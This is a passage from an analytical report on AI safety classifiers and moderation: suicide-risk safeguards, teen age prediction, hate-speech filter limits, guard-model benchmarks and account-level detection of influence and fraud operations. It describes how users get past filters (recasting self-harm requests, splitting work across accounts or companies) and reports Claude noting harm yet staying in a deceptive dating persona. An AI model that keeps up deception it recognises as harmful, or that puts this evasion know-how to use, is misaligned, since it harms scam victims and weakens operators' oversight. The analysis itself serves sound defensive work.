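Human review also needs a high threshold because reviewers' time is limited. If OpenAI's reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 1.5 million users a week, the company would need over 6,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content it has to read. Trusted Contact limits the workload by covering only people who enrol, so it does nothing for anyone else.

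### How chatbots have performed

OpenAI's own tests measure how well the model responds. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, according to OpenAI's automated scoring, up from 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. In a separate comparison of difficult cases, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

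Across OpenAI's mental health tests, clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. The 91% therefore measures how closely the model follows the company's written guidance, which is only partly the same as giving an answer any good psychiatrist would approve.

Outside testers have been more critical. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers. According to Education Week (2025), Meta replied that the tests took place before it had made important updates.

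The non-profit's research institute then tested the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), is especially useful because it measured both kinds of error. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a helpline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch.

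| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource, on the 201 prompts that needed one | 77% | 74% |
| Named a helpline, on the same prompts | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a trusted adult, on the same prompts | 87% | 94% |
| Gave any crisis resource, on suicide and self-harm prompts that needed one | 88% | 88% |

None of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. It was more likely to offer crisis help to a teenager asking about ADHD than to one who needed it. A single unnecessary referral does little harm, but the institute worries that teenagers who see too many will stop reading them, so even a helpline should be offered only when there is some sign of risk.

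The fall in helpline mentions is harder to judge, because a doctor or parent may be more useful than a helpline to someone with long-standing depression, and the institute's clinicians found much of the content sound. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused the fall.

The drop in follow-up questions is a clearer loss. Before the launch, almost every answer to a prompt that called for crisis help contained a question, often to check, for example, whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain. After the launch, only 13% did. These questions work like the second test in breast screening, and a user who is fine can answer them in a few seconds.

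The institute also tested parental alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert. The institute received only four alerts during all its testing, each from an account with weeks of such conversations. It concluded that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of any one message.

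OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). That could explain many of the failures. The institute answered that some accounts, it does not say how many, had been linked for long enough and still produced no alert. If alerts do require a long history, OpenAI has chosen to avoid frightening parents over one remark, and will miss some teenagers the first time they ask for help.

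### When the same words come from someone who is safe

Novelists write suicide notes for their characters. Widows ask why a husband killed himself, and nurses ask which doses are dangerous. A classifier that looks for suicidal language will flag many of these messages, and a person in danger can word a request the same way. In one of the institute's tests, a tester playing a 13-year-old asked for help with self-harm, then recast the request as a school project and as a question about cooking.

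A graded response makes some of this overlap tolerable. The novelist can ignore a helpline number and still use the scene. The bereaved person may welcome the same number or take it as a way of ending the conversation, depending mostly on whether the chatbot also answers the question. The nurse loses more, because a refusal withholds information needed for work. Operators could verify clinicians as they verify security testers, but a verified nurse can also be suicidal, so verification is weaker evidence that a request is safe than it is in cybersecurity.

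People who have recovered pose a different problem, because their history is real evidence of risk. In the base rates that Spittal and colleagues use, 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year, compared with 1.5% of the general population, so their odds are about 12 times as high. A truthful mention of a recent hospital stay for self-harm is therefore as informative as a typical prediction algorithm. But the figure covers only the first year, and someone who mentions an attempt from a decade ago probably faces a much lower risk. If the chatbot treats every mention of past self-harm as an emergency, people will learn to leave it out, and the operator will lose that evidence.

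### Risk that builds over a conversation

A teenager may begin with homework, mention trouble sleeping an hour later and never write an alarming sentence. Suppose each of 20 gloomy messages has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A filter that judges them separately, with a threshold of 10, flags none of them. If the messages were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and the conversation would pass the threshold at the 13th message. Real messages are not independent, since one bad mood can produce all 20. Multiplying their ratios therefore exaggerates the risk, and the operator has to model the conversation as a whole.

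The chatbot's own behaviour can also deteriorate. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* recounts that the next month, the outside assessment with Stanford reported that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. The two tests used different conversations, and the outside one covered four companies' chatbots, so both findings may be right.

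Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI sends break reminders, and teenagers stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where one appeared. But the youth institute's testers saw no reminders during three-hour sessions that they had split across several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the time a person has spent, which is another example of Axelsson's unit of analysis problem.

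A system that relies on accumulated history is also weaker if the user can erase that history. After describing signs of psychosis, one tester claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

### Guessing who is under 18

The teenage safeguards apply only to accounts that OpenAI believes belong to teenagers. Many young people give a false age, so in January 2026 the company began using another classifier to estimate it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the classifier uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage settings, which limit depictions of self-harm among other things. An adult can reverse the decision by sending a selfie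 to an identity-checking company.

The classifier misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sherwood News. It also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with teenage settings, some of whom considered the age check an invasion of privacy.

Suppose 5% of the people who register as adults are really minors, and the classifier mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Out of every million such accounts, it would find 44,000 minors, miss 6,000 and misclassify 47,500 adults, so only about 48% of the accounts it flagged would belong to minors. Defaulting to the teenage settings is reasonable if the restrictions are mild and easy to remove, but an adult writing a novel about suicide would have to either provide a selfie or use a restricted chatbot.

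The youth institute's results were worse than a 12% miss rate would suggest. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camps. Some prompts said the user was 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged it, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. At a 12% miss rate, the chance of missing all of even three independent accounts is about 1 in 600. The classifier may need more than a week of activity, or adults pretending to be children may not use ChatGPT as children do. Either way, telling ChatGPT the user's age did not change which safeguards applied, even when it acknowledged that age.

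Errors in age prediction reduce the recall of every safeguard that depends on it. Suppose the classifier recognises 88% of teenagers who registered as adults, and 20% of those link a parent's account. If the detector catches 80% of serious disclosures and reviewers approve 90% of the alerts they should, a parent hears about 13% of the cases. Catching every serious disclosure would raise that to 16%, whereas having every recognised teenager link a parent's account would raise it to 63%.

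## Hate speech and harassment: when people disagree about the right answer

Two careful people can apply the same written rule to the same comment and disagree about whether it is hateful. One might read it as an insult to immigrants and the other as a crude remark about immigration policy. A filter for hacking requests is mostly missing one fact, whether the user has permission, and anyone who learned that fact could say whether the filter was right. With hate speech, people who know all the facts may still disagree, and a better model can't settle their disagreement.

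### How disagreement limits a filter's score

Researchers usually test a filter by comparing its decisions with labels from human reviewers. When reviewers disagree, the label depends partly on who gave it, and no filter can predict that from the text.

Suppose one randomly chosen reviewer labels each of 1,000 comments. The ideal filter has access to the share of all reviewers who would call a comment hateful, and flags the comment if that share is more than half.

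| Comments | Reviewers who would call them hateful | Labelled hateful, on average | Flagged by the ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 70% | 35 | 50 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| 800 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The filter flags 100 comments, and 85 of them are labeled hateful, so its precision is 85%. In total, 115 comments are labeled hateful, so its recall is 74%. If it flagged the next 100 comments too, recall would rise to 100% but precision would fall to 58%. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because this filter already uses all the information the text contains about the labels.

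A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which comments are hateful. Two reviewers would agree on 94% of these comments, mainly because so many are plainly harmless. But when one reviewer calls a comment hateful, the other would agree only 73% of the time. The ideal filter therefore matches the labels better than a second careful reviewer would.

Using the majority view of five reviewers makes the labels more consistent and raises the ideal filter's precision to 92% and its recall to 85%. But on each of the 150 disputed comments, 30% of reviewers would still think the filter had made a mistake, and reviewers from another country might produce a different majority.

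Appeals against platforms' decisions show how far two readings of the same rule can differ. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions for users in the EU, applying each platform's own rules. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 70% of 1,433 cases where the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, and in 45% of 77 cases where the platform had removed a post as hate speech. These figures greatly overstate everyday disagreement because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and software probably made some of the original decisions. The disagreement rate was even higher for suspected fraud, at 80% of decisions to leave posts up. The clinicians in OpenAI's mental health tests, who agreed on 71% to 77% of answers, may be a better guide to how often experts disagree.

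Test scores are consistent with a ceiling. The ideal filter in the example has an F1, a common measure that takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 79%. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores for six models on two collections of labelled messages, and all fall between 76% and 83%, although the models differ greatly in size. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports about 78% on both collections for a very small guard model (a ready-made classifier that developers can attach to a chatbot).

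This isn't proof, because the models may share the same weaknesses. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its model, which works from a written policy. Some of that advantage could be real skill, and some could come from learning the labelers' habits.

### Meta's two thresholds

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would accept missing more harmful content in some categories to reduce the amount it removed by mistake. Meta's chief executive introduced the change in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, saying it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression" (Zuckerberg, 2025). In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day from its platforms, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

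A precision of 80% to 90% is far better than any of the older screening programmes achieved, but at three million removals a day, it would still mean 300,000 to 600,000 wrong removals.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching automatically for illegal and high-severity content, but for less severe violations it began relying more on users to report a post before it acted. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, lists violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment as the three areas where Meta scaled back its own searches.

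In effect, Meta set a low threshold for some harms and a high one for others, and announced it. A user's report works like an additional test. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks the rule on hate, and users report 20% of those posts and 0.1% of the rest. About 17% of reported posts then break the rule. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 0.8% if it screened every post, but 62% if it screened only reported ones, assuming that its errors are independent of the users'. Recall would fall from 80% to 16%, and Meta would act on a hateful post only after a user had seen and reported it.

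AI companies can't easily copy this approach. When someone asks a chatbot to write an abusive message, usually no one else is in the conversation, and the target sees the message later, on another company's service.

The table shows how much the role of software varies between categories on Facebook in the EU. The data cover January to June 2025 and come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

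| Category | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals that restored the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 94% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% | 46% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16% |

Meta relies least on software for content whose meaning depends most on context. Nudity is visible in the picture, whereas "I'll kill you" may be a threat or a joke between friends. Threats of violence are more serious than nude photographs, but software removes far fewer of the threats by itself, so severity alone doesn't explain this pattern.

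The last column shows a surprisingly low figure for hateful conduct, which one might expect to produce the most successful appeals. One likely reason is that Meta leaves doubtful posts up and removes only the clearer cases. Another is that the person who hears the appeal may interpret the rule as the first reviewer did. The figures cover only people who appealed, and some restored posts relate to appeals from earlier periods.

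### What happened to errors and abuse

Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved by the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter, they had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision for the first time: more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

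Much of the fall in mistakes probably came from removing fewer posts. If the share of removals that are wrong drops from 15% to 9% and the number of removals stays the same, mistakes fall by 40%. To cut mistakes by 75%, a company would also have to remove 58% fewer posts. This estimate is rough because it combines American and worldwide figures, but outside evidence supports it. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

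It is harder to tell how much more abuse got through, because Meta doesn't give recall alongside these precision figures. It instead estimates the prevalence of violating content from samples that reviewers label, and reports that prevalence stayed much the same in most categories, with some exceptions. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes an increase in Meta's first report after the change. Later in 2025, Meta again measured more bullying and harassment on Facebook, but attributed the increase largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, so measured harassment can rise even if users' behavior doesn't change.

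Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy on the day of the announcement (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Among other things, the new text allows users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that Meta's stable figures are therefore unlikely to reflect what is happening on its platforms. For example, suppose 20 in every 10,000 posts that people saw were hateful under the old definition, and the number then doubled to 40. If the new definition covered only half of those, measured prevalence would still be 20 in 10,000.

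Outside studies found more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. According to ASIS International, abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

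Both could be right. Abuse of politicians can triple without noticeably changing the average across all Facebook content. The comparison also uses the number of abusive comments, not their share of all comments, and politicians may have received more comments of every kind after a new administration took office. It is still good evidence that conditions worsened for some of the people abusers target most.

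Other evidence from critics is weaker. CCDH's figure of 277 million more harmful posts a year, reported in NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*, is only a forecast. In a survey by campaign groups, reported by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 77% of respondents said they felt less safe expressing themselves. That matters because harassment can silence people, but the survey didn't measure how many abusive posts there are.

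Free speech groups welcomed Meta's admission of error. The digital rights group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta recognised how many mistakes automated flagging had caused. The American group FIRE argues that people who think a platform censors their side move to smaller platforms where everyone agrees with them, and that the groups that form there become more extreme.

Critics doubted Meta's motives. Fortune (2025) quotes Ben Leiner, who lectures at the University of Virginia's business school, calling the change "a tactic to earn favor with the incoming administration" that also reduces the cost of moderation. EFF itself objected that Meta had relaxed its rules selectively, particularly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

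These reactions are partly about different decisions. Meta began requiring more evidence before removing a post, and it also narrowed what it prohibited. Someone can support the first change to protect innocent users but oppose the second. Because Meta announced both on the same day, outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to the rise in abuse.

### Whether guard models do worse on diffuse harms

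Comparisons of guard models have produced conflicting results. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that covers 11 categories of harm. Besides specialised guards, they tested six general models by asking each one whether a prompt was harmful. These included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

| Category in BELLS | Recall of the six general models |
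|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 100% |
| Harassment and discrimination | 97–100% |
| Fraud and deception | 93–100% |
| Malware and hacking | 90–100% |
| Disinformation | 70–80% |
| Expert advice | 3–30% |

The models recognised harassment almost as reliably as weapons requests. This may be partly because Mariaccia and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful only if their reviewers agreed unanimously, after discussion if necessary. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the disputed cases that make hate speech difficult. Each category also has only about 30 harmful prompts, so one prompt changes a score by about three percentage points.

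*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on a much larger collection of 79,331 samples. On average, the models caught 78% of suicide and self-harm samples, 71% of violence, 62% of hate speech, 54% of harassment and 43% of threats. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 57% of the harassment prompts in BELLS but only 19% of the harassment samples in this collection.

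The source of the samples explains some of these differences. All 173 suicide samples came from a collection that people had labelled. Most of the threat samples came from ordinary web text that another program had scored for toxicity, and the models generally did worse on that text than on the other material. Models therefore seem to do worse on diffuse harms when a test includes subtle, everyday examples, but they can do as well on some diffuse harms as on narrow ones when the test includes only blatant examples.

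Neither study reports false-positive rates by category, and recall alone can make a poor filter look good. PoliteGuard, which Intel built to detect rudeness, caught 84% of harassment in the test by Harsh and colleagues. But its overall results imply that it also flagged 54% of the safe samples, slightly more than a coin toss would have.

The labels also depend on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. Program scores supplied 31,583 of the 43,393 unsafe labels, and a sample counted as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the precision of Alibaba's Qwen Guard fell from 97% to 34% and its recall rose from 71% to 92%, because the labels changed while the guard's decisions stayed the same.

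### From a benchmark to real traffic

Benchmarks contain far more harmful material than real traffic does. In the collection that Harsh and colleagues used, 54.7% of samples are unsafe. Across all types of violation, Meta removes less than 1% of what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Even among the comments to members of Congress, CCDH classed only about 1.3% as abusive.

The next table applies the precision formula to published error rates. GPT-4's error rates come from BELLS, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen Guard appears twice because it has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either harmful or safe.

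| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% is harmful | Precision if 0.1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 1.5% | 98% | 37% | 5.5% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 47% | 7% | 89% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as harmful | 84% | 46% | 69% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Harsh and colleagues recommend counting "controversial" as harmful, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. In their data, this catches about 16,000 more unsafe samples and wrongly flags about 14,000 more safe ones, or less than one false alarm per additional catch. If 1% of traffic were harmful, the same choice would produce about 104 false alarms per additional catch. An operator might accept that ratio to catch credible threats, but few would to catch ordinary insults.

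False-positive rates in real use may be lower than in this test, since many of its safe samples are rude but fall just short of the cut-off. Some researchers therefore add plainly innocent material. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), for example, tests guards on mathematics problems, programming tasks and school science questions. An operator needs to know the false-positive rates for both borderline and innocent material, because a filter that never flags mathematics problems may still flag many arguments about religion.

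Guards with similar detection scores can also differ widely in false alarms. *Exstill* reports that its larger guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, scored within a point of one version of Qwen Guard at detecting harm but flagged 9.8% of harmless test items, less than half the Qwen version's rate. This gap suggests that many of the Qwen version's false alarms are avoidable.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

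Some false alarms are simple mistakes rather than matters of disagreement. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which every reviewer would recognise as a question about failing an exam.

The example comes from XSTest, a 2024 collection of safe prompts with alarming words. Researchers were still using it in October 2026. OR-Bench is a more recent source of such prompts. *DARWIN* (2026) trained a guard on OR-Bench's harmless prompts and then tested it on XSTest. Keeping training and test prompts separate is good practice, but well-known prompts tend to end up in training data. Guards may then handle those prompts better than equally innocent ones that nobody has collected. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*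 points out that there is also no common standard for evaluating guards.

Some requests contain hateful language even though the user isn't attacking anyone. A teenager may paste in an abusive message and ask how to reply, or a teacher may quote a slur to explain its history. A filter that evaluates the whole request can usually distinguish these uses from abuse, but one that matches particular words can't.

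People disagree about insults that members of the insulted group use about themselves. Some gay people use old insults as friendly names, while others find the same words offensive whoever says them. Filters that react to the words will flag members of the insulted group more than most other harmless users. In the week of Meta's announcement, EFF noted reports that the company's mistakes had included heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content.

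### Different error rates in different languages

The share of automatic removals that Meta later reversed on Facebook in the EU also differs by language. Meta reports 5.9% for Slovenian, 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. These figures cover all its rules, not only the one on hateful conduct. A shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation, because Slovenian and Maltese are both small languages and are at opposite ends of the range.

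The figures don't show that the software treats Italians worse than English speakers. Italians may appeal more often, and Meta cautions that some reversals aren't errors and that some errors are never reversed.

Even when a filter works equally well in two languages, a larger share of its removals can be wrong in the language where harmful posts are rarer. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly removes 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1% of posts in one language are harmful, 11% of removals in that language will be wrong. If only 0.3% are harmful in the other, 29% will be wrong, even though a harmless post is equally likely to be removed in both. To find out whether speakers of one language face more false alarms, Meta would have to take a random sample of harmless posts in each language and count how many its software removes.

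## Influence operations and fraud: harm that no single request shows

Influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In these operations, and in much fraud, most requests to an AI model are ordinary. The harm comes from the number of messages, from coordination between accounts that seem independent, or from what somebody outside the conversation wrongly believes. For example, one person might request 50 tweets welcoming cheaper electricity and post them under invented names. Someone reading one of these tweets would find nothing objectionable in it, whereas people who disagree about a hateful comment can at least read the words in dispute.

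### Seventy newsrooms behind one account

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which also described the five biology projects, describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising agency used a single Claude account to supply about 70 fake local news sites. The agency asked for original articles and rewrites of real journalists' stories, with a political slant to suit each country. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles.

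An honest newspaper editor might ask for any one of those rewrites, so a filter that blocked them would also block opinion writers and campaign staff. But the agency changed sides depending on the client, and sometimes had the same story rewritten in opposite directions for different audiences. A sincere partisan would rarely ask for both versions. A filter that scores one request at a time cannot find that evidence, because it appears only when the two requests are compared.

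Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. Other evidence was on the open web. The sites used the same hosting, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

A per-request filter would have had a better chance against an operator in Kenya, who ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and revealed the deception by telling Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. But the operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops, so a filter that caught the political requests would also flag a good deal of marketing. Anthropic found this account only after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

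### Romance that would suit an honest app

A Chinese studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users who wanted to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls to ease users' suspicions.

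The studio asked Claude to play a character and keep a conversation going. Makers of honest companion apps, whose customers know they are talking to software, give much the same instructions. Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", which is slightly too strong. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, and in a few exchanges Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. But makers of honest role-play apps also tell their characters not to break character, so the instruction is weak evidence of fraud. The advertising was stronger evidence, and so were developers' documents about hiding parts of the apps from app store reviewers.

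Anthropic doesn't say what first exposed the network. Most of the accounts came through resellers, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. The studio may have lost its access because of how it obtained its accounts, regardless of what the personas wrote.

### Price enquiries from Moscow

In the third case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, draft price enquiries in three languages and write tender documents. The goods included German magnetometers, solar wafers for spacecraft and oxygen equipment for aircrew, all of which have civilian uses. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably the Russian government and defence industry. It says such activity is particularly hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

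That description fits the price enquiries, but the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A per-request filter trained to recognise sanctions evasion could have flagged those briefings, though it would also have flagged requests from some compliance lawyers. Blocking the briefings would have achieved little by itself, because the enquiries did the harm and would still have gone through.

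To stop the enquiries, an operator has to apply the evidence from the briefing to the rest of the account, and the result depends on how the evidence is combined. Suppose an account sends 999 price enquiries, each with a likelihood ratio of 1, and one briefing with a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the ratios gives 1,000 for the account, which is strong evidence, while averaging them gives about 2, which is very weak evidence.

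### The paperwork behind the posts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a similar operation, a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members asked ChatGPT to translate messages and to write as invented lovers and financial experts. They also produced images of forged passports and legal notices, which a per-request filter could catch more easily than romantic messages. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, where some conversations with victims took place.

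Users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the people sending the messages were trafficking victims.

In another case, accounts that probably belonged to a Chinese company asked ChatGPT for short comments complaining that data centres raise household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that opinion. But the same users also asked it to polish work reports about building believable personas and keeping them undetected, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

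In all these cases the public-facing messages looked more innocent than the operators' internal documents. This may partly be because companies are more likely to catch operators who write their internal documents with a chatbot. A Russian operator who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic seems to have done most of the planning offline, and Anthropic learned of that operation from outside investigators.

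### Adding up weak evidence

Both companies therefore look beyond single requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". The simplest way to do this is to add up the scores of all requests from one account.

Suppose harmful users' requests score on average only 0.2 standard deviations above harmless users' requests. A filter can do almost nothing with a single request at that separation. Over n requests, the gap between the two groups' total scores grows to 0.2n. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √n, because high and low scores partly cancel out. The separation between accounts is therefore

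d′ = 0.2n / √n = 0.2√n

The third column below gives recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% of accounts. The last column repeats the calculation with a small correlation, which the next part explains.

| Requests per account | Separation (d′) if independent | Recall if independent | Recall with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14% | 5% |
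| 400 | 4.0 | 82% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 99.9% | 12% |

If the requests are independent, evidence that is almost worthless on its own adds up to very good evidence over 400 requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) supports the general idea with experiments on users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. A detector that tracked a user's earlier queries consistently beat one that judged each query alone, though detection remained difficult, especially when users mixed in innocent requests.

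The method works only if there is some separation in individual chats. If the dating studio's chats had been identical to an honest companion app's, the total separation would have been zero even over a million chats.

### Where the sum goes wrong

Requests from one account, like gloomy messages from one user, are rarely independent of each other. For example, every request from an agency that writes promotional posts for honest clients will look slightly suspicious, because the agency's job is promotion.

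A correlation of 0.01 means that 1% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between accounts of the same kind, and the other 99% from differences between requests. If the correlation is ρ, the separation becomes

d′ = 0.2 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, this approaches 0.2/√ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.01. Recall then cannot exceed 14%, however many requests the account sends. To raise recall above that limit, an operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as the French agency's opposite versions of one story.

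The sum also fails if one person spreads the work over many accounts. A person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. If someone spread 400 independent requests evenly over 29 accounts, each account would have about 14, and recall per account would drop from 82% to about 1%. The chance of catching at least one of the 29 accounts would be about 24%, which is still useful if investigators can trace the others from the one they catch.

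Some operators also split their work across companies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no single company had the whole record.

The opposite problem arises when many innocent people share one account, as a reseller's customers do, because their combined requests can look like those of one suspicious person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines both problems with 91 tasks that models refuse. The tasks break down into 365 pieces, for which the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests, or about 31 per piece. They conclude that if harmless requests also come from new identities, and nobody can tell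 these apart from an attacker's, stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless users.

Evidence also takes time to build up. Suppose an operator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of an account's requests and acts when the product reaches 1,000. An honest account has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that level. With a separation of 0.2 and independent requests, a harmful account takes about 350 requests on average to reach it. The dating apps' users received up to 94 messages each on average, so a lone scammer who sent that many to each victim could send all the messages for three victims and most of those for a fourth before the operator acted. The Kenyan operator could have obtained 17,500 tweets from 350 batches.

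The dating network as a whole sent 350 messages about every three minutes, so Anthropic would have had plenty of evidence almost immediately if it had known which accounts belonged together.

### From accounts to networks

Investigators link accounts through shared hosting, reused templates, matching posting times and tips from other companies. Each link adds evidence that no single account contains. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's investigators followed promotional posts to the website of the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the posts came from accounts very likely based in Russia. The investigators checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong authors' names. OpenAI's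 models hadn't written the articles, so no filter on ChatGPT could have examined them.

A network investigation can wrongly link people to each other. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute rejects OpenAI's account and that some researchers say the institute falsely listed them as affiliates. OpenAI acknowledges that some real people in Israel may have represented the institute and that it can't determine their relationship to the Russian operators. Outsiders can check whether an article is a copy, but they can't check the account data that tied the posts to Russia.

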